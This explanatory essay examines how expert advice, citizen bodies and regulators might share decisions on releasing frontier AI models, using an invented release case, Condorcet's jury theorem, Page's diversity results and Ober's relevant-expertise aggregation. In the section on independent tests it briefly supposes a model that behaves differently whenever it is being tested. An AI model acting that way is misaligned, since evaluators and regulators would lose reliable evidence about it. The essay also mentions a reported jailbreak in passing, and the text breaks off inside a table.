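# Expert judgement and democratic authority in public decisions about AI oversight

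## What has to be decided when AI is overseen, and who takes part?

Public oversight of AI means setting, checking and enforcing conditions on how companies train, test, release and use AI systems. Oversight decisions require technical knowledge that few people have, yet they bind everyone. Political theorists have long asked how a self-governing community can draw on experts' knowledge without giving experts the power to rule. Proposed answers range from better ways of averaging experts' estimates to assemblies of ordinary citizens chosen by lottery. In one proposal, which the classicist and political theorist Josiah Ober calls relevant-expertise aggregation, a body judges the options separately in each relevant field, with advice from experts, and then combines the weighted results.

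The problem is hardest for frontier AI, the most capable current systems. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines these systems by what they can do and sets no fixed threshold for size or training compute, because the boundary changes with the technology and with the tools and permissions a system is given.

### A release decision

Suppose that an AI developer has finished a new frontier model. (The case and its figures are invented.) Tests suggest that the model finds and exploits software flaws about as well as a good professional, which would help both those who defend hospital and bank networks and those who attack them. By law, the developer must ask a regulator for permission before release, and the regulator has thirty days to answer. It can let the developer release the model to anyone. It can allow release only to vetted users, such as security teams that prove their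 identity and accept monitoring. Or it can hold the model back until the developer has better safeguards.

The middle option is the least developed of the three. Developers' safety frameworks and the thresholds in existing law set out what a developer must do as capability rises, but *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that they contain little about who may then have access to that capability.

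Governments already face choices like this one, with less time and less procedure. In early June 2026 the US president signed an order for a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. The order expressly creates no mandatory licensing, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a law firm's summary. Within two weeks, according to unnamed sources in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), US officials gave Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, 90 minutes to take down two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos. The sources said Amazon had warned officials of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards, that could expose Fable's cybersecurity capabilities. The government imposed export controls,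 and Anthropic took both models offline. Axios concluded that the United States could now stop a frontier model but had no clear answer as to who should decide to do so, on what evidence, or how the public would know that the decision was justified.

In *United States*, the lawyer Jonathan Tam describes several bipartisan bills in Congress that would require evaluation before deployment or a means of shutting down dangerous systems. None had become law by late November.

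### Fact, value and procedure

The likelihood of serious misuse is a question of fact, though one that allows only estimates because it concerns the future. It depends on how often the model succeeds at realistic attacks, how many people would try them, whether the safeguards withstand determined attempts to get past them, and what attackers can already do with older models. Evidence can show that an answer to any of these questions is wrong.

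No test of an AI model can settle how much risk is acceptable, or for whose benefit. Suppose everyone agrees that, within a year of a model's release, there is a one in twenty chance that attackers will use it to shut down a hospital network, and that defenders will use it to fix thousands of security flaws. Some people would accept the release and others would oppose it, even if both groups had read the evidence correctly. The gains and losses also fall on different people, since the developer's shareholders and customers benefit from an early release while patients bear part of the risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the same point about countries, noting that infrastructure damage a rich country could absorb may be catastrophic elsewhere.

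Standard risk management separates deciding how much risk is acceptable from estimating how large the risk is. In the sequence that Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) describe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk, then analyses likelihood and consequences, and only then compares the result with the criteria. This order is a safeguard because a regulator who saw the estimate first could choose a criterion to fit it. However, outsiders may have no say in the criteria. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 0% for its process of defining tolerable risk, having found no evidence that the company had asked the public what it would accept or had sought regulators' views. One company's score does not show what the rest of the industry does. In a survey cited by *Intolerable Risk Threshold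 Recommendations*, between 51 and 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set the thresholds for intolerable risk, which suggests that many are uneasy about leaving this to developers. "Third parties" could mean a parliament, a standards body or a panel of the experts' own colleagues, so the survey is weak evidence for choosing any one of them.

Oversight also needs a procedure that sets who decides, by when, and how the decision can be appealed. The deadline largely determines who can take part. Ninety minutes is enough for a few officials to confer by telephone. Thirty days would let a regulator commission tests and question experts. A citizen body needs longer. The French Citizens' Convention on Climate, which Ter-Minassian (2025) describes in *Democratizing AI Governance*, brought together 150 people for seven sessions over several months. Such a body could not answer the regulator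 in time, but it could have met a year earlier and advised on how much risk the regulator should accept in later cases.

Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, doubts that the main check should happen at release. She told Axios that companies have such strong commercial reasons to launch fast that any check required before release will come under pressure and could be rushed. She would rather have someone assess the most capable models inside each company at regular intervals, such as every quarter, partly because staff can misuse an unreleased model and adversaries can steal it. Her proposal changes when models are assessed, but someone must still judge what the results mean and decide what to do about them.

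The question of who can appeal a regulator's decision is easy to overlook. A developer whose model is held back knows at once that it has lost something and has lawyers to contest the decision, but the people a release would harm do not yet know that it would harm them. If only the developer can appeal, appeals will tend to correct refusals that were too strict but not approvals that were too lax.

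### Where to set a danger threshold

Many of the questions that matter most in practice mix fact and value, and the usual example is the threshold above which a model counts as too dangerous to release. A little arithmetic shows how the two combine. Leave the middle option aside for a moment. Let *p* be the probability that the model, once public, gives attackers serious help that they could not get elsewhere. Let *L* be the loss if the regulator releases the model and this happens, and *C* the loss if the regulator holds back a model that would have done no such harm. Releasing then has an expected loss of *p* × *L*, and holding back has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *C*. Holding back is the better choice when

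*p* > *C* / (*L* + *C*).

Two members of the regulator's board might both accept the experts' estimate that *p* is 5% and still vote differently. One thinks a harmful release is 99 times as bad as a needless delay, so her threshold is 1% and she votes to hold the model back. The other thinks it is 9 times as bad, so his threshold is 10% and he votes for release. More testing would bring them to agree only if it moved the estimate below 1% or above 10%.

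Specialists can estimate part of the loss *L*, such as how many hospitals would lose their systems and for how long. The rest depends on a value judgement, such as how a week without a hospital compares with a year's delay to a useful product. An expert who reports that a model is "safe" has therefore already applied some threshold, perhaps without noticing, and a regulator learns more from the estimate and the reasons for it than from the verdict.

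Legal thresholds also involve value judgements, though they look more technical. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model presents systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, and a US order, since revoked, set the threshold for reporting duties at 10<sup>26</sup>, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* records. An engineer can count operations, but the count is only a proxy for danger, so someone had to choose how many harmless models to burden to catch a harmful one. The two thresholds triggered different duties, so the tenfold gap between them doesn't show that the EU was more cautious than the US.

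### The four parties

A domain expert has tested knowledge in one field that bears on the decision. The release case needs several: security researchers on what the model can do, hospital managers on how an outage would affect hospitals, economists on what delay costs, and lawyers on what the regulator may order. None of them is an expert on the whole decision. *Expertise, policy-making and democracy* (Christensen, Holst and Molander, 2022) draws the same lesson from the coronavirus pandemic, in which epidemiologists knew more than most people about how a virus spreads but had no special knowledge of how to weigh deaths against lost schooling or civil liberties. Experts also have wishes of their own, including good standing with colleagues and sometimes with ministers. Critics accused the scientists who advised Britain to postpone its lockdown in spring 2020 of attending too closely to what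 politicians wanted. Experts answer mainly to their peers for the quality of their work, and voters cannot remove them.

Developers know the model best because they trained it, hold the test results and decide what outsiders see. They want to sell it, but many of their staff also want it to be safe, and some of their leaders ask for regulation, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), does in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A company answers to its owners, its customers and, where the law makes it liable, the courts. Many of the leading experts on frontier models work for developers, so the person with the best knowledge may also have a stake in the result.

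A citizen body is a group of ordinary people, usually drawn by lot to reflect the population, who deliberate on a public question. Its members know what it is like to depend on the hospital, bank or job in question, and they learn the technical part from experts. They share no single interest, which is much of the reason for convening them. Ter-Minassian distinguishes this deliberative model, in which small groups spend time on structured discussion, from broader participatory democracy, in which as many people as possible vote, answer surveys or send in comments. Members return to private life afterwards and voters cannot remove them, so their limited accountability comes from publishing their reasons and from whoever acts on their findings.

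The public authority, here the regulator, has the authority to make binding decisions for a political community and answers to it through the legislature, the courts and eventually elections. It knows the law and its own past cases, but must get much of the other information it needs from the other three. Its officials want to carry out their mandate and avoid blame for a disaster or for stifling an industry. Relying on developers for information is one way a regulator can be captured, meaning that its decisions shift towards the interests of those it is meant to regulate.

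### Advising, recommending, vetoing, deciding

All four can take part in the release decision, with very different amounts of power. Those who advise supply facts or judgements that bear on the choice, as when a panel puts the chance of serious misuse at 5%. Those who recommend name an option, as when the panel urges release to vetted users only. The regulator can still refuse, though the law may require it to explain why. Those with a veto can block an option but cannot replace it with another. Those who decide choose the option that binds everyone, and they answer for that choice.

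European law partly separates expert advice from decisions. The AI Act has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which the European Commission describes as an advisory body. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may send a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level. At least a simple majority of the panel must agree to the alert, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, an unofficial copy of the implementing rules. The alert must give facts and reasons but need not propose a remedy. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, then has two weeks to process it and either starts measures or closes the file, according to Springlex's *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts* (2025). Where necessary, the Commission may request that the developer restrict,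 withdraw or recall the model, under the European Commission's *Article 93*. Before that, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, in which the experts have no formal part. The developer can bargain over the outcome there by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding before declaring the matter closed.

A power to block a release means little unless the law also specifies what happens if nobody acts. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposed US framework that would require CAISI, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to evaluate models before release. CAISI could delay a release and advise on it but not stop it, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute notes that the свеight of this advice would depend on whether CAISI had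 the staff and tools to keep up. Amodei's legislative outline goes further by including government authority to block models deemed unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. The regulator in the invented case has more power than either proposal would give, because it can also impose the middle option. Even so, much would depend on what its statute provides if it has not acted by day thirty-one.

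### Technocracy, epistocracy, epistemic democracy

Technocracy is government in which specialists have the authority to make decisions because of their technical competence. The word can describe a whole regime, but it more often describes particular offices. Many countries, for example, have delegated decisions on interest rates to independent central banks, as Christensen and colleagues note. A technocratic answer to the release question would let a board of engineers and security specialists choose among the three options. The board would then decide how much risk is acceptable as well as estimate how much there is. Parliament might have created the board and might be able to abolish it, but no elected person would make the decision.

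Epistocracy is a system in which people's political power, such as their right to vote or stand for office, depends on how much they know. A country that gave extra votes to citizens who passed an examination in politics would be partly epistocratic, as would one that held a referendum on frontier models and let only people with a relevant degree vote. A country can have technocratic agencies without being an epistocracy, so long as every adult has an equal vote for the legislature that has authority over those agencies.

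Epistemic democracy is the view that democratic procedures are valuable partly because they tend to reach good or correct decisions. They may also be valuable for other reasons, such as the equal respect that an equal vote expresses. The view assumes a standard of correctness that is independent of the vote. For example, whether releasing an AI model would do more harm than good does not depend on what a majority believes. An epistemic democrat can give experts a large role as advisers. But the view depends on the empirical claim that, under suitable conditions, many people of modest knowledge judging together do about as well as, or better than, a few who know more.

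## When do many judges beat one?

The oldest mathematical argument that many judges can beat one was published in 1785 by the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician. His jury theorem concerns a group that chooses between two options by majority vote. It assumes that one option is correct, whatever the group decides, and that every voter has the same probability, above one half, of choosing it. It also assumes that the voters are independent, so learning that one of them is right gives no information about whether another is. Under these assumptions, a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as it grows.

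Take three voters who are each right 60% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, a little more often than any one voter. In general, let *p* now stand for one voter's probability of being right. For an odd number *n* of voters, the probability that the majority is right is

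Σ *w*<sub>k</sub> *p*<sup>k</sup> (1 − *p*)<sup>n − k</sup>, summed over every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*,

where *w*<sub>k</sub> = *n*! / (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!) is the number of ways to pick which *k* voters are right.

| Each voter is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 65% | 75% | 98% |
| 51% of the time | 51% | 53% | 58% |
| 40% of the time | 35% | 25% | 2% |

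In a large group, the share of voters who are right settles close to *p*, each voter's chance of being right. The majority is therefore almost certainly right if *p* is above one half and almost certainly wrong if *p* is below it.

Christian List and Robert Goodin extended the theorem to choices among more than two options, such as the three facing the regulator in the release case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains this extension. When the option with the most votes wins, each voter only has to be more likely to pick the right option than any particular wrong one. With three options, for example, it is enough for each voter to pick the right one 40% of the time and each wrong one 30% of the time.

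Whether voters are equally accurate matters much more. Suppose an expert who is right 90% of the time decides alone, and then two people who are each right 60% of the time join her with equal votes. The majority of the three is right only 79% of the time, because the newcomers can outvote her. Matching her accuracy without her would take about forty independent voters who are each right 60% of the time. Giving more accurate voters more weight avoids the loss, but it requires knowing who they are.

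### When the judges share their evidence

A secret ballot stops people from copying each other's votes, but it doesn't make those votes independent if everyone has read the same report. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several influences that voters can share, including evidence, concepts and methods, and a noisy room. These usually make people right or wrong together, so the majority corrects fewer individual mistakes.

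Suppose a regulator asks a panel whether a model can break into hospital networks, and every member adopts the result of the same test, which is right 70% of the time. A panel of 5,000 is then right 70% of the time, just like a panel of five.

Real experts sometimes misread a test. If each member reads this one correctly 80% of the time, she is right 80% of the time when the test is sound and 20% of the time when it misleads. The test is sound 70% of the time, so her overall accuracy is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%. A majority of eleven such members is right about 69.5% of the time. The vote cancels out nearly all the misreadings, but adding more members cannot raise the group's accuracy above 70%. With independent errors, 101 people with the same 62% accuracy would be right about 99% of the time.

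Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann proved a version of the jury theorem that allows for shared evidence. They assume that voters are independent once the shared evidence is fixed, and that the evidence helps voters more often than it misleads them. Larger groups still do better, but their accuracy levels off at the probability that the evidence supports the right answer, plus half the probability that it supports neither answer.

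Influential colleagues can have a similar effect. In another model from this literature, each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability. Suppose everyone, including the leader, is right 60% of the time when judging alone, and the others copy the leader half the time. When the leader is wrong, each of the others is right only 30% of the time, so a large group is nearly always wrong too. Overall, the group is right about 60% of the time, no more often than the leader alone. Even copying one time in five is enough to cause this, since everyone else's accuracy then falls to 48% when the leader is wrong.

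Experts on frontier AI are especially likely to make the same mistakes. Few people can test an unreleased model, so all twenty members of a panel may be relying on the same evaluation, perhaps one that the developer wrote. If the testers missed some of the model's capabilities, all twenty will tend to underestimate it. Members who trained in the same research groups may also overlook the same dangers, and members who share an employer or a funder may have the same reasons to understate or exaggerate a danger. A vote of 18 to 2 on such a panel is therefore weaker evidence than the same vote among twenty people who had each examined the model separately.

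A regulator in this position would often gain more from running a new test than from having more people interpret the old one. If three teams run independent tests, each right 70% of the time, the majority result is right 78% of the time. However, separate tests can share a fault. For example, a model that behaved differently whenever it was being tested would mislead all three teams.

Discussion also makes votes less independent, because members then draw on each other's sources. But it usually makes each member better informed, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is likely to improve most groups' judgement. Some groups, though, spread misleading evidence or follow a bad leader.

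### Averaging different estimates

Regulators often need a number rather than a yes or a no. In 1906 the statistician Francis Galton looked through the entries in a competition at a cattle fair to guess the weight of an ox, and found that the median guess was within 0.8% of the true weight. Scott Page, who studies complex systems at the University of Michigan, has a theorem about averages that helps to explain such successes. His diversity prediction theorem is the equation

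crowd error = average error − diversity.

The crowd error is the squared distance between the group's average estimate and the truth. The average error is the mean squared distance of the members' estimates from the truth, and diversity is their mean squared distance from the group's average.

Suppose three analysts estimate how many hospitals an attack would disrupt. They say 26, 32 and 44, and the true number is 30. Their squared errors are 16, 4 and 196, which average 72. The group's average estimate is 34, and the analysts' squared distances from it are 64, 4 and 100, which average 56. The crowd error is 72 − 56 = 16, which equals the squared distance between 34 and 30.

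The equation is algebra, so it holds for any set of numbers, whether or not the members are independent. The group's squared error is therefore never larger than the members' average squared error, but the best member can still come closer than the group, as the analyst who said 32 did here.

The equation also doesn't imply that a more diverse group is more accurate. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) points out that this follows only when the groups have the same average error, and adding diversity often raises that error. If the analyst who said 32 is replaced with one who says 92, diversity rises from 56 to 776, but the average error rises more, from 72 to 1,352, and the group misses by 24 hospitals instead of 4.

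Page also gives a formula for the squared error that a group of *n* people can expect:

expected squared error = *B*² + *Var*/*n* + *Cov* × (*n* − 1)/*n*.

*B* is the members' average bias, *Var* is how much a typical member's estimate varies by chance, and *Cov* is how much members' chance errors move together. As the group grows, the middle term shrinks towards zero, but the bias and the shared errors remain. Pooling methods that are better than a plain average can reduce these errors only if someone has some idea which experts are biased, and in which direction.

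### Does diversity beat ability?

Lu Hong and Page also studied groups whose members build on one another's work. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), they reported that a team drawn at random from a pool of capable solvers did better than a team of the best individual performers. They used "diversity" to mean differences in how people represent a problem and try to solve it, not necessarily differences of race, gender or age, as the University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks* explains.

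*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a small example of how a mixed group can beat copies of its best solver. There are four possible solutions, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, in rising order of quality. The best solver can improve *a* to *b* and *c* to *d*, but cannot improve *b*. A weaker solver can only improve *b* to *c*. Starting from *a*, the best solver stops at *b*, and ten copies of it would stop there too. If the two solvers take turns, they go from *a* to *b* to *c* to *d*.

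Hong and Page's simulation has the same structure on a larger scale. As the mathematician Abigail Thompson describes it in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), 2,000 positions are arranged in a ring, each with a value, and solvers try to find the highest value. A solver is a list of three different step lengths between 1 and 20. It moves forward by one of its steps whenever that leads to a higher value, and it stops when none of the three does. There are 6,840 possible solvers, and ten picked at random did better together than the ten with the best individual scores. Hong and Page argued that this happened because the best solvers tend to be alike, so they stop in the same places.

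In *Democratic Reason*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2009) built a case for democracy on this work. She divides democratic decision-making into deliberation, in which people solve problems together, and voting, in which they predict which proposal will work best. Diverse ways of thinking help with both, and including more people tends to add diversity. In a later version of the argument, which Romaniega quotes, she adds that nobody knows in advance which problems a country will face, so nobody can pick out the few people whose ways of thinking it will need. She therefore favours including everyone on equal terms and, where a smaller body has to decide, choosing its members at random instead of electing them. If she is right, the many will judge better than any few, and experts cannot claim a right to rule on the ground that they know best.

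Landemore illustrates deliberation with the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which all but one of the jurors at first believe the defendant is guilty. A juror who grew up in the slums knows that nobody would use a switchblade the way the prosecution claims. Another clue suggests that a key witness was not wearing her glasses. No juror could have reached the right verdict alone. But the film is fiction, and the example also supports choosing jurors for their expertise. The juror who explained the switchblade knew the most about knives, and a selector who had known the case would depend on a knife could have chosen him for that reason.

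She also sets out Page's conditions for his result. The problem must be hard, the solvers must be reasonably capable, they must not all get stuck on the same solution, and both the pool of solvers and the team drawn from it must be large enough. She accepts that a majority will amplify a prejudice that most citizens share, but thinks disastrous results are unlikely where people have some political competence and society encourages dissent.

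Thompson criticized both the theorem and the simulation. The theorem was false as Hong and Page had stated it, because they had not ruled out two solutions having equal value. Solvers could then switch back and forth between the two without getting closer to the best solution. An extra condition fixes this, but she argued that the repaired theorem is trivial.

Her illustration uses six solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly produce a group that contains all six. If the die is thrown 10,000 times and the best fifty solvers are picked, they will almost certainly all be copies of the best one. The theorem's assumptions already imply that all six together always find the answer, that no solver always finds it alone, and that copies add nothing. The "diverse" group therefore wins because it contains the best solver and the five others. An employer who compares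 twenty random applicants with the twenty highest scorers faces a different choice, because people are not identical copies and so the top twenty may also differ from each other.

Romaniega extends this criticism to Landemore, who had said that a random group of people who think differently would do better than "a bunch of Einsteins". Hong and Page simply assumed that a million Einsteins would do no better than one, and the theorem gives that result only because of this assumption. Romaniega also changed other assumptions, for example by letting members of the diverse group disagree and reach deadlock, and proved that ability then beats diversity. His proof shows how much the conclusion depends on the assumptions one chooses, and he does not offer it as a finding about society.

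The simulation is harder to dismiss because it compares ten random solvers with ten good ones that differ from each other. Thompson reproduced the result but attributed it to randomness, which often improves algorithms. The groups she built to be as diverse as possible on Hong and Page's measure did worse than the median of 200 random groups.

Most of the replies to Thompson concern this part of the dispute. The philosopher Daniel Singer argued in 2019 that diversity does explain the result, but that Hong and Page's way of measuring it is flawed. Their measure compares two solvers position by position, so it counts the lists 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 as completely different, although they contain the same steps. The sample groups that Thompson printed give Singer's reply some support. On Hong and Page's measure, her random group scored 131 out of a possible 135 and her group of the best solvers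 scored 120, a modest gap. But the random group's lists contain 19 of the 20 possible step lengths, while the best group's contain only 10. One pair of groups is too little evidence to settle the question, but it fits Hong and Page's explanation that the best solvers were too alike.

The theorem is still trivial after Singer's reply, and it is still unclear how far the simulation applies to people. Thompson filled the ring with random values, so a solver's success on one such ring gives little reason to expect success on another. A good security researcher, though, can apply what she learned on one system to the next. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicated Hong and Page's models and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models give no reliable evidence of when. *Network structure shapes the impact of diversity in collective learning*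 reports that studies of real groups have found both good and bad effects of diversity.

### Citizens and technical questions

The philosopher Fabienne Peter imagines a town deciding whether to build a bridge, where all that matters is whether the bridge would stand. The town engineer can work this out, so a vote would be pointless and possibly dangerous. None of the theorems above gives the town a reason to overrule the engineer. In *Betting Democracy on Epistemology*, Michael Hannon discusses the example as a challenge to epistemic democracy.

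Some questions in the release case are like this one. Whether a model can break into a hospital's network is a technical matter, and without help most citizens would be guessing. A majority of 151 independent guessers is right half the time. Citizens who leaned one way would do worse in some cases. Suppose that each is right 80% of the time when a model is dangerous but only 40% of the time when it is safe, because new technology alarms them. A large assembly would then catch nearly every dangerous model but also judge nearly every safe one dangerous. Expert briefings could correct this, but if all the members rely on the same briefing, the assembly will be about as reliable as the briefing.

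Research also gives reasons for caution about relying on groups. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reviews earlier work suggesting that individual ability tends to matter more than diversity for hard technical or mathematical problems, while diversity tends to matter more for estimating quantities. *The more the merrier?* found that large groups may not be preferable for complex problems where it is hard to show that an answer is right. Many questions about AI risk are of that kind, which is a difficulty for large expert panels as well as for citizens.

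However, the release decision also depends on how a ward copes when its computers fail, which safeguards busy staff will switch off, and who goes without care in the meantime. A nurse, a hospital porter and a patient on dialysis may each know something about this that a security researcher does not, and they are less likely to share her mistakes. Landemore's argument is most plausible here, where it requires only people with different relevant knowledge and a discussion in which they can use it, not the Hong–Page theorem. An equal vote on the whole decision may waste that knowledge, because the nurse's vote counts no more on wards than on software. Ober's relevant-expertise aggregation offers one way around this.

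## How does relevant-expertise aggregation work?

In *Democracy's Wisdom*, Ober (2013) presented relevant-expertise aggregation as a middle way between deliberation and the independent voting of Condorcet's jury theorem, two standard accounts of how a group can judge well. He wanted a procedure that could meet a deadline and let the group set its own agenda, and he thought neither account offered both.

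In relevant-expertise aggregation, voters choose among several options on a matter of common interest. They need only be minimally competent. They listen to experts in each field that bears on the choice, assess the experts' reputations and arguments, and vote. According to *Relevant Expertise Aggregation*, the abstract of a talk on the scheme, the group then combines its votes field by field.

### From a shared interest to a decision

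Ober's *Epistemic democracy in classical Athens* illustrates the steps with the example of a state facing an enemy attack by sea. Suppose the state can fight the fleet, defend the city walls, or pay the enemy to leave.

The voters must first share an interest, here the survival of the city. Someone who hoped for an enemy victory could agree with the others about every fact and still vote for the worst plan.

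Next, the voters list the relevant fields. Ober names military strategy, shipbuilding, public finance and manpower, and observes that no one person is likely to know everything required. The voters also leave out irrelevant fields. Plato's Socrates claims that when the Athenian Assembly discussed shipbuilding, it refused to listen to anyone who lacked expertise in naval architecture. If next year's emergency is a flood, the city can reuse some of what it learned about money and manpower, but it will need people who understand levees. Ober concludes that no fixed set of experts can handle every problem a state will face over time.

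The voters then compare the options one field at a time. For shipbuilding, they ask whether the yards can finish enough ships before the enemy arrives. For finance, they ask what each plan would cost. Fighting at sea might rank first on strategy and last on cost. Most voters cannot check a shipwright's calculations, so they have to judge which shipwrights have been reliable and whose arguments stand up to questioning.

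Finally, the group combines the results. Each relevant piece of knowledge should have its "appropriate weight" in the final policy, as Ober puts it. One simple way to make this exact is to give each option a score in each field, and each field a weight, so that the weights add up to 1. Then

total for an option = the sum, over all fields, of (weight of the field × the option's score in that field),

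and the group adopts the option with the highest total. The Athenians did no such arithmetic. They weighed one field against another informally, through the speakers they chose to listen to and the way they voted.

### Aristotle's argument and the Athenian Council

The scheme goes back to a passage in Aristotle's *Politics* (book 3, chapter 11), which compares a multitude to a single person with many feet, hands and senses. Different people judge different aspects of a matter, Aristotle writes, and together they judge the whole. *AI Ethics with Aristotle*, a white paper by Ober and the philosopher John Tasioulas (2024), also cites his comparison of the multitude to a potluck dinner, which can be better than a meal that one person provides.

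Relevant-expertise aggregation works only if the members know different things, just as a dinner is poor if all fifty guests bring bread, even good bread. A Condorcet jury, by contrast, gains from extra members even if they all have the same kind of knowledge, as long as they make their mistakes independently. Aristotle adds that the person who lives in a house sometimes knows more about it than the architect.

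Scholars disagree about how much power the passage gives the many. Aristotle also discusses the people's role in electing officials and holding them to account, and on one reading those tasks need general good judgement more than a share of expertise. His argument also depends on citizens having enough education and virtue to judge well, as Ober and Tasioulas point out.

Aristotle's argument leaves open how people who know different things find one another, and why they would share what they know. Ober looks for the answer in the Council of 500, which the Athenian reformer Cleisthenes set up after a popular uprising in 508 BC. The Council prepared the agenda for the Assembly, where every citizen could vote, and ran the city's daily business. Each of ten new tribes sent fifty men to the Council for a year, chosen by lottery at least in later times. Cleisthenes formed each tribe from coastal,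 inland and city communities, so farmers and fishermen had to work with potters.

Ober argues that pooling knowledge is hard because people need a reason to share it, an easy way to pass it on, and a way to sort useful knowledge from the rest. Knowledge can be worth more to its owner if it stays secret. (An AI developer with unpublished test results has the same reason to keep quiet.) Ober imagines a councillor called Poseidippos, a poor man from the coastal village of Prasiai, to show how the Council dealt with these problems. On his first day, Poseidippos knows only the two other councillors from his village. He cannot offer large dowries for his daughters, so he hopes that useful friends will help his children marry well.

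He therefore gets to know men from other places. He learns about pottery from one and olive farming from another, and he finds out whom to trust on which subject. Councillors on duty eat and sleep in the same building, so they can easily talk. Others copy him, and by the end of the year the Council has a good idea of whom to ask about what. Ober draws on the sociologist Mark Granovetter, who found that information spreads between close-knit groups through "weak ties", friendships between people whose other friends don't know each other.

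Poseidippos is fictional because no councillor left a detailed account of his year, so this explanation of the Council's success is a hypothesis. Some evidence fits it. Athens was the most successful of more than 1,000 Greek city-states on several statistical measures, and its state did more in war, public building and domestic programmes during the democratic period than before or after it. Participation also spread. In Claire Taylor's study of about 2,200 politically active Athenians, the wealthy made up 19% in the fifth century BC and 11% in the fourth. Ober says that these figures are consistent with his model but do not prove it.

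Athens also had silver mines and tribute from its allies, which could explain part of its success. Its institutions did not prevent the catastrophic expedition to Sicily in 415 BC, which Ober counts as a failure of knowledge. In *Democracy and Political Knowledge in Ancient Athens*, Somin (2009) agrees that Athens did better than rival oligarchies and tyrannies and that its institutions reduced the dangers of political ignorance. He is less persuaded by part of what Ober concludes from this. The citizen body was also narrower than "democracy" now suggests, with about 30,000 adult men and no women or slaves.

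### Experts who rank, or citizens who vote

Judging options by field can mean two different procedures. In the first, the experts in each field rank the options, and an official or a formula combines the rankings. In the second, citizens hear the experts, then judge the options and vote. Ober's scheme is the second kind, because its voters decide based on experts' reputations and arguments.

The first procedure is quicker, and a regulator could complete it in thirty days. However, a security researcher's ranking mixes her estimate of the danger with her view of how much danger is acceptable, as does a verdict that a model is "safe".

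Citizens who vote after hearing an expert can accept her estimate of the risk but reject her view of how much risk is tolerable. They can also take account of disagreement within a field. If seven security researchers favour holding the model back and three oppose it, a majority ranking reflects only the view of the seven, whereas citizens might find that the three had the better argument. This process takes more time, and voters may mistake confidence for competence.

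Ober and Tasioulas describe how the Athenian Assembly handled experts. About 6,000 to 8,000 citizens attended each of its forty yearly meetings. A herald read out each item, with the Council's recommendation if there was one, and invited anyone who wished to speak. The crowd called out its approval or disapproval and soon drove off speakers it thought inexpert. The presiding councillors listened for a proposal that could win wide support, and citizens then voted by a show of hands, often almost unanimously.

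This is good evidence that a large crowd can sort speakers by field, but weaker evidence for combining votes field by field, because the citizens ended with a single vote on a whole proposal. Near-unanimity is also ambiguous. Ober and Tasioulas describe "virtuous cascades" towards the best option, but people who raise their hands because their neighbours did add little to the group's accuracy.

In a Condorcet jury, nobody has to talk or know who the experts are. The group receives a question and a list of answers, and every vote counts equally. Athens had a similar institution, ostracism, which citizens could decide to hold once a year. Each wrote a name on a piece of pottery, and the man with the most votes went into exile for ten years. There were no official candidates or speeches. Ober interprets ostracism as a way of pooling independent guesses about which politician most endangered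 the city, a question on which there were no relevant experts.

He adds that nobody could check the answer, because exile prevented the future that the voters feared. A regulator that holds back an AI model has the same problem, because it never finds out what attackers would have done with the model that year.

Open-ended deliberation lets participants notice that they have all been asking the wrong question, or invent an option that was not on the list, but it may never finish. Relevant-expertise aggregation keeps the discussion but ends it with a vote, which suits a decision with a deadline. A group that uses it well would start by discussing which options and fields to consider, since the vote cannot correct a poor choice of either.

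### The release decision with numbers

Suppose the regulator in the invented release case asks experts in four fields to rank its three options. The fields are cybersecurity, biosecurity, economics, and access, which is the study of who gets to use a new technology. "Restricted" means release to vetted users only. An option scores 2 for first place, 1 for second and 0 for last.

| Field | Hold | Restricted | Release |
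|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Biosecurity | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Economics | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Access | 0 | 1 | 2 |

If cybersecurity has a weight of 0.4 and the others 0.2 each, restricted release wins with a score of 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.2, but different weights can change the winner.

| Weights (cyber, bio, economics, access) | Hold | Restricted | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
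| 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.0 | **1.2** | 0.8 |
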